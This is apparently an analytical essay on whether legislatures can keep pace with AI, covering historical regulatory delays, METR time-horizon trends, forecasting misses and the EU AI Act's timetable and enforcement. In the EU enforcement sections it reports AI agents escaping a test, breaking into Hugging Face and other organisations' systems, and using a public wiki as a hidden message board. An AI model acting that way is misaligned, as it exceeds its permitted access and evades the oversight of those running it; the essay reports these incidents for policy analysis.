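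Preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD) tests an IVF embryo for inherited disease before doctors transfer it to the womb. Researchers demonstrated the principle in rabbits in 1968, but there was little serious interest in using it for people until 1986. In *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) use archives and parliamentary records to argue that Powell's bill in the British Parliament helped to increase that interest. Powell opposed embryo research but approved of PGD, and demanded evidence that scientists were working on it. Campaigners made PGD a central argument for embryo research, and work on it increased. A London team announced the first pregnancies five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, and the team's leader thought the news had changed opinion in Parliament.

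Another possible explanation for the timing is a new method of copying tiny amounts of DNA, which drew the field's attention in late 1986 and which the team used to achieve those first pregnancies. Theodosiou and Johnson answer that animal researchers had managed without the method, so technical limits alone cannot explain the long lack of interest. Johnson was one of the scientists who campaigned against Powell's bill, so he knows this history well but has a stake in it. The political pressure probably mattered, but how much is uncertain.

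The pacing problem remains even if Jasanoff is right, because a rule against a particular harm can be late even when public policy has shaped the technology from the start. The American government helped build the roads on which cars became faster and more numerous, decades before it set safety standards for the cars. Johnson complained in 1966 that the country built "superhighways for supercharged automobiles" yet could not prevent 50,000 deaths a year. But Jasanoff's argument undermines the idea that governments are powerless until they pass a special law. They can also use funding and patents, and NIH's control of research money was enough to support its guidelines.

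### Where to start counting

The length of each delay depends on the starting date. Braude, for instance, asks whether the history of the British Act begins with the birth in 1978, since scientists had first fertilised a human egg in the laboratory in 1968. The table gives an early and a late starting date for each case.

| Rule | Early start | Delay | Late start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law, 1966 | Mass car use, 1920s | About 40 years | First Senate hearing, 1965 | 1.5 years |
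| US drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide patent, 1954 | 8 years | Link to birth defects, 1961 | About 1 year |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Pollack's warning, by 1972 | At least 4 years | Call for a moratorium, 1974 | 2 years |
| British embryo law, 1990 | First human IVF, 1968 | 22 years | Warnock report, 1984 | 6 years |

The car law was the slowest of the four when measured from the early dates but the second fastest when measured from the late ones. Measured from the late dates, both American laws that followed harm also took less time than either of the early rules. The delay from the late dates is mostly the time institutions take to act once they are paying attention. The delay from the early dates also includes years in which nobody knew of a danger or nobody in power chose to deal with it.

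Four hand-picked cases also cannot show how often governments act in time. Histories tend to record disasters and famous successes, and fears that faded before anyone wrote a rule leave less evidence. The cases differ in more than timing, since the early rules mainly governed laboratories and clinics, while the late ones governed products that large companies sold to the public. Early action may have been easier because the industries were small, and AI companies look more like carmakers in size.

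None of the four technologies improved nearly as fast as AI. A safety standard based on what engineers knew in 1959 would still have been useful for the cars of 1966. The British Act has lasted more than 35 years, but it does not cover embryo-like structures that scientists now grow from stem cells, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) has found a strong case for extending the 14-day limit to 30 days. The limit has lasted this long partly because human embryos develop no faster than they did in 1984. AI models keep changing, so a rule based on what they can do may be out of date by the time it applies.

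## How fast AI capabilities, releases and use have moved

The speed of AI can mean how quickly models become more capable, how often developers release new ones, or how quickly people and companies start using them. Capability is growing much faster than use, so the time a government has to act depends on whether a harm comes from what a model can do or from how many people rely on it.

### Time horizons

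The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check.
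2. It pays experienced professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates.
3. It gives the model suitable tools, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

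GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). GPT-5, from August 2025, has one of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. These horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the models can work alone, and AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster. GPT-5's roughly even chance of success at two-hour tasks is also an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

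*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). For the period since 2024, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with a larger new set, so the change of tasks alone shortened the estimate by almost a fifth.

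The trend is otherwise fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest professionals tended to attempt the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Outside software, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for science questions and mathematics contests were also doubling every two to six months.

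METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the latest AI models. Since May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it has warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

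### The four-month claim

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that two studies independently found that AI capabilities have doubled about every four months since 2024. McGuire argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* that, at that rate, the best models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 presidential election, an increase that would take about eight doublings, or 32 months.

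One of the two sources, the website AI Digest, presents METR's data without adding its own measurement. The other, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), is independent of METR. It tested 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept the model's answer without changes. The July 2026 version gives a doubling time of 2.7 months, so a figure of four months does not exaggerate the growth in task length.

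In Mertens and colleagues' data, success depends only weakly on task length, and doubling the length lowers the success rate from 60% to about 58%. A model therefore needs to improve by only about two percentage points to handle tasks twice as long equally well, so a 250-fold increase in task length does not imply that models become 250 times more capable. Mertens and colleagues also express the same progress as a failure rate that halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Over 32 months, a doubling time of 2.7 months multiplies task length by about 3,700, while a failure rate of 30% falls to about 14%.

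How steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer also affects how much warning governments get. On METR's software tasks the fall is steep, so models can go from nearly always failing at a given length to nearly always succeeding within a short time. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern "crashing waves" and the gradual, broad improvement in their own data a "rising tide". They conclude that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond to labour-market disruption. That conclusion may not apply to cybersecurity, which is among the fields METR tests.

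### Acceleration at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

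The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

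Outsiders cannot fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A legislator who planned around the estimate would have to trust METR's judgement.

Figures from two other developers suggest that AI is much less capable in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out to about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly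 between June and October than extrapolated.

Some of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and unclear goals. Naam also compares the companies' data with extrapolations, so part of the gap may come from errors in the extrapolations rather than in METR's measurements. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of an employee's job.

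### Intervals between releases

METR's log of new measurements gives a rough idea of how often each developer releases a better model. Its dates are when METR published the results, which can be weeks after a model's release.

| Developer | First and last models in the log | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5.4 | April 2025 to April 2026 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview | April 2025 to May 2026 | 80 days |

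Each row covers five intervals and counts models that METR added on the same day as one step. The true intervals are shorter because METR skips some models; in May 2026 it had not yet measured Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Many of these releases were small improvements that may not each need a new rule, but short intervals still leave less time for testing. METR says that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is a substantial part of a 72-day interval if a government wants results before release and has several developers to cover.

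The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has passed from one developer to another 12 times since March 2023, according to the website Globaia, so regulators would need to watch more than the current leader.

### Legal time in AI time

If the length of tasks that AI models can finish doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a legal delay of L months, the formula used in the discussion of the pacing problem. With a doubling time of four months, task length grows 8-fold in 12 months and 64-fold in 24. The text of the EU AI Act was fixed in mid-2024, and the EU's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models began 24 months later. At that growth rate, if the best models could finish one-hour tasks when legislators settled a text, the best models would be able to finish 64-hour tasks after the same delay.

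The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, 2019–2025) | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 4 months (McGuire) | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17 times | 295 times |
| 2.7 months (Mertens and colleagues) | 22 times | 474 times |

If an acceleration like the one METR reported at Anthropic applied to time horizons, a rate twice as fast would cut the doubling time from four months to two and raise the 24-month growth factor from 64 to 4,096. At 1.3 times the old rate, the low end of METR's range, the factor would be about 220. Nobody has shown that the acceleration carries over to time horizons, since Anthropic's index uses a different scale.

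None of these factors measures danger. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not show how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is. Danger depends on what the task is, who can use the model and how good the defences are. It may also rise in steps. If a complete cyberattack takes an expert 20 hours, AI's progress from one-minute to one-hour tasks may matter less than its progress from 15-hour to 25-hour tasks, although the first change is almost six doublings and the second is less than one. Difficulty does not rise evenly with task length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship bends for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes.

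The conversion is most useful for rules that name a specific capability or technical threshold. It is less useful for a duty to report serious accidents, because a 64-fold change in two years does not make that duty proportionally less suitable.

### Slow adoption

Workers have taken up AI much more slowly than its test scores have risen. At the end of 2025 they were using it for 5.7% of work tasks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In Mertens and colleagues' study, models did an acceptable job unaided on about 60% of the tasks it covered. The study left out physical work and tasks in which AI would save little time, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but these exclusions probably do not explain a tenfold gap. Spending on AI has grown faster, with OpenAI and Anthropic together reaching $100 billion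 in annualised revenue by July 2026. Todd sees no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, getting people to use them and reorganising the economy around them. They argue that the later stages depend on how quickly people and institutions change. Workers have to learn new habits, managers have to redesign jobs, and in fields such as medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners rebuilt them and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well, which would give governments time to observe problems and respond.

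The argument is persuasive for harms that grow with use. Job losses, biased decisions by employers and dependence on a few suppliers all require many organisations to adopt AI, so a regulator can study the early adopters before the rest follow. In the earlier notation, slow adoption delays E, the date on which the technology becomes very difficult to change. But regulators may still have little time. If the share of work done with AI doubled every year from 5.7%, it would pass 45% in three years, and many laws take longer than that.

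With cyberattacks, one capable group can do great damage even while most of the economy has not adopted AI. McGuire writes that AI tools already surpass the best professionals at finding critical flaws in secure software. Slow adoption may make this problem worse, since defence requires many organisations to act. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a program with a serious flaw, and each month 10% of those still exposed install the fix. After six months about 5,300 remain vulnerable, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

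On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and that governments should strengthen defences outside the model instead of trying to keep malicious users from getting it. If a software company repairs a flaw before selling the product, every customer is safer without having adopted any AI. This works best for new software with automatic updates and much less well for old hospital or factory equipment. It also requires defenders to have the strongest models at least as early as attackers. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion in general, a government may therefore have very little time to prepare for cyberattacks. Slow public adoption gives no extra time to prepare for damage caused while a developer is using a model internally.

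### Forecast errors

A government could make up for a slow legislature by starting early, but only if it could predict what models would be able to do when a law took effect. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

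| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
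| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous one by the end of 2027 at 7%, and now calls that estimate "woefully off".

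Todd attributes the errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. The misses are therefore not independent, because one wrong assumption about the trend would make many forecasts too low. Forecasters may have since corrected this mistake, so today's forecasts are not necessarily too low.

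Some forecasts were also too high. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) noted that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. Todd says events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Its creators nonetheless moved their forecasts earlier after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

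Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or output by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account and suggests that a government can plan for gradual economic change more confidently than it can predict a model's abilities two years ahead. A law that names particular abilities depends on the less reliable kind of forecast. In this period, a legislature that relied on typical expert predictions would usually have prepared for weaker models than those released.

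## The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft contained no rules for general-purpose AI models, which few people outside the industry had used at the time. The Commission gained enforcement powers over the developers of these models 63 months after the draft was published. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, the core of the original draft, will start to apply on two dates, 79 and 87 months after publication. Negotiation took up less than half of that time.

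### The timetable

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models apply | 51 |
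| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, enters into force | 63 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 63 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps applies | 67 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply | 87 |

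The table below splits the delay, in months, into the negotiation before the Act entered into force, the transition that legislators planned from the start, and the postponement they added later.

| Part of the Act | Negotiation | Planned transition | Postponement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 39 | 6 | 0 | 45 |
| Powers over general-purpose models | 39 | 24 | 0 | 63 |
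| High-risk uses | 39 | 24 | 16 | 79 |
| High-risk AI in products | 39 | 36 | 12 | 87 |

Even if Parliament and the member states had approved the draft the day it appeared, a 24-month transition would have left the Commission without powers over general-purpose models for two years. Companies need time to change their products and authorities need time to hire, but the length of a transition is a political choice, and legislators allowed only six months for the bans.

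The Act also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models a year before the powers to enforce them took effect. The European Commission describes the year from August 2025 as a planned period in which developers had to comply and its AI Office, the department responsible, held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely during that year on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. But the Commission did not announce the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel could not raise alerts for the first ten months.

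During that year the Commission could ask for access to a model but could not compel it. In May 2026 its officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic about its Mythos model and request access for the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and by 10 September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By then the Commission could have demanded access, so it is unclear how much ENISA's access depended on the companies' goodwill and how much on the new powers.

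Developers have even longer, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. This exception is less important because developers replace their models often. GPT-5, for example, came out five days after the cut-off.

### General-purpose models in a draft about uses

The 2021 draft based a developer's duties on the "intended purpose" of its AI product. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict duties for high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Chatbots had to disclose that they were machines, and most other software faced almost no new rules.

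Regulating a system by its intended purpose works for a program that ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Its developer could have sold it without taking on any of the high-risk duties. A small company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to document training data it had never seen and correct faults in a model it could not change.

Member states had been discussing how to regulate general-purpose AI systems since 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, their ministers adopted a position that would have extended some high-risk duties to these systems and left the details to a later Commission act. ChatGPT made the issue too prominent to postpone. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a text with separate duties for developers of "foundation models". France, Germany and Italy objected that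 November and proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no sanctions.

Under the compromise of December 2023, developers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

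Negotiators agreed on these rules only a year after ChatGPT's release, largely because they already had a bill to put them in. The Commission's powers to enforce them took effect 32 months later, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Over those 44 months, the best models' time horizons grew from a few minutes at most to many hours.

The rules did not become obsolete in the meantime, because most describe risks rather than particular abilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that developers must address. Both became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing before release, but its text already described this type of harm.

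### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The high-risk duties depend on technical standards in a way that the rules for general-purpose models do not. For instance, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies write harmonised standards that turn such words into procedures and tests. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself what the Act requires and risks a penalty if an authority disagrees.

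In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the work continued into 2026, partly because the Commission had made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began work on a text that was still changing.

Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating the bodies that would enforce most of the high-risk rules. A year later, the European Commission was still reminding member states that enforcement depended on authorities being "properly designated and adequately resourced".

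Companies and the US government also pressed for delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause, which a Commission spokesman publicly ruled out. In August President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. According to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay in September but stressed that the standards had to be ready and the national authorities in place. Neither condition was met, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the duties.

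It is hard to tell how much of the postponement came from lack of capacity and how much from political pressure. The EU kept to its dates for the rules on general-purpose models, even though the companies' letter asked for a pause on those too and American developers had most to lose from them. Those rules did not depend on the missing standards or the national authorities, since developers could follow a code of practice and the Commission would enforce the rules itself. Lack of capacity therefore probably mattered more than pressure alone. Pressure may still have decided how the EU responded to that lack, because legislators could have let the postponed duties start on time and told authorities to be lenient at first.

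### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards bodies finish early.

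The amendment also moved some supervision to Brussels. The AI Office now oversees AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. This spares those companies from dealing with several national authorities, but it adds work for an office with about 140 staff.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, eight months after it was proposed and six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The Act had taken 39 months to reach the same stage. The Omnibus was faster partly because changing a date is much easier than writing a law. Legislators also had a strong reason to hurry, since without a deal the duties would have applied before the standards were available.

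The ban on nudification apps, which create fake nude or sexual images of real people, is better evidence of speed because it added a rule instead of delaying one. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, was not in the Commission's November proposal. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok chatbot (Bloomberg, *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Legislators then added the ban to the Omnibus, and it began to apply on 2 December, a little over ten months after the investigation opened.

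DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, appeared in 2019, more than seven years before the ban. As with American car safety, lawmakers were slow to address a known harm until it became a public scandal.

The legislators who added the ban were also already considering a suitable bill, as negotiators were when ChatGPT appeared and Congress was when thalidomide made the news. Without the Omnibus, the Commission would have had to propose a new amendment, and Parliament and the member states would have had to find time for it. How fast a legislature responds to a scandal therefore depends partly on what it happens to be working on.

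### The Commission's powers

Four articles of the Act set out what the Commission can do to developers of general-purpose models:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and reports on a model's risks.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or the scientific panel raises an alert. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
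- Under Article 93 it can require a developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
- Under Article 101 it can impose fines.

Christoph describes the first three powers as escalating steps. Before it demands measures, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. If the commitments address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This can be far quicker than litigation, though it gives the developer a say in the remedy.

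The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for such cases, but that figure comes from the Act's rules on misleading national authorities.

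The ceiling on fines depends on the previous year's turnover, so it threatens fast-growing companies less. If a developer triples its revenue every year, 3% of last year's turnover is 1% of this year's. Such a company would probably worry more about a recall than a fine, since a recall would immediately lose it European customers.

The Commission applies these powers directly. National authorities do most of the enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and Christoph notes that critics have accused some of them of applying the law inconsistently or lacking resources. Central enforcement removes that source of delay but makes the outcome depend heavily on one office and its political superiors.

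### The first four months

The Commission's first serious cases involved OpenAI and Anthropic, and arose before it could act on them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo's Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission before they told the public. This early warning counts in the Act's favour because the Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, although the companies might have briefed the Commission anyway.

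The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

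Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, but Borak (2026), writing for the news service MLex, gives the same number as the total for all subjects. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office, so the first round was closer to routine supervision than to a response to the summer's incidents. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

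In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said two days later that the company had filed an incident report, but would not say when. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot judge whether the reporting duty worked.

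Later that week, Cornelißen recounts, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models. "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the high-risk duties did not apply. The Commission did have the power to recall models, but it had not yet ordered any developer to do more than answer questions.

In October the AI Office sent the two companies formal requests, having found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relies on a report by Euronews. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on losses of control. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen maintained the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents. But critics within the EU complained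 about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the investigations open in December, about five months will have passed since the incidents. Based on the intervals between releases in METR's log, each company would typically release about two better models in that time.

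If the Commission enforces the AI Act at the pace it has enforced the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the first fine would come in late 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. The Commission opened a DSA case against X in December 2023, four months after the law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms, and imposed its first DSA fine almost two years later. Christoph argues that the early DSA cases still changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to investigate. If so, the time to a first fine overstates how long a law takes to have any effect.

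### Slowness or adaptability

The AI Act is a good example for people who think governments are too slow. The EU started before most other governments but still had no enforcement powers when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied to developers for eleven months by then, but it did not prevent the break-ins. The high-risk duties will not apply to medical devices until more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

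A more optimistic view is that the EU did not need a new law after the incidents. Officials knew of them early, had a list of relevant risks in the Act and gained the power to demand documents within days. Legislators had also revised the Act within two years of its entry into force. That revision is evidence against Dickinson and Frazier's worry about regulation in general, that an early law will inevitably lock in its mistakes.

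Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different parts of the Act. The pessimistic one fits the high-risk duties best, because the EU could not build the standards and authorities those duties required in the time it had allowed. The optimistic one fits the rules for general-purpose models better, though it depends on what happens next. Quick requests for information will have achieved little if the Commission opens no case or if courts decide that the Act does not cover testing.

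The ease of amendment also has drawbacks. The Omnibus mostly relaxed the Act, so companies that prepared early for the high-risk duties spent money sooner than they had to. Other companies may now expect a second postponement and delay their preparations, which would make it more likely. Tech Policy Press also describes growing criticism of the EU's digital rules from the Trump administration, so pressure for further changes remains.

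The AI Act is only one case, so it cannot show how long such laws usually take, even in Europe. The GDPR took 76 months from proposal to application, while the DSA took 32 to apply to the largest platforms. The EU also needs agreement between a directly elected parliament and the governments of its member states, so a country with a single dominant party might move much faster. But the Act does show that a democratic government can pass binding rules on frontier models and revise them quickly, and that starting early does not guarantee that enforcement will be ready in time.

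Faster negotiation would not necessarily have produced a better AI Act. Negotiators on the DSA reached a political agreement in 16 months. At that speed, the EU would have settled the AI Act in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, probably with much weaker rules for general-purpose models or none. The slow negotiation gave legislators information they could use, which is consistent with the argument for waiting.

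A quick first law followed by a quick amendment might have done better still. If the Commission had proposed rules for general-purpose models in January 2023 and legislators had taken eight months, as they did over the Omnibus, the rules would have entered into force in September 2023, eleven months before the actual Act. This assumes legislators can agree to impose new duties on powerful companies as quickly as they can agree to postpone existing ones. The ban on nudification apps is some evidence that they can, but it was narrow and followed a scandal, and few politicians wanted to defend the apps.

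## The veto of California's SB 1047 and what followed

In 2024 California's legislature took less than seven months to pass SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and in November 2026 he recommended several powers similar to those in the vetoed bill.

### What the bill required

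In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth as many calculations. The bill also covered large modifications of such models if the modifications cost more than $10 million.

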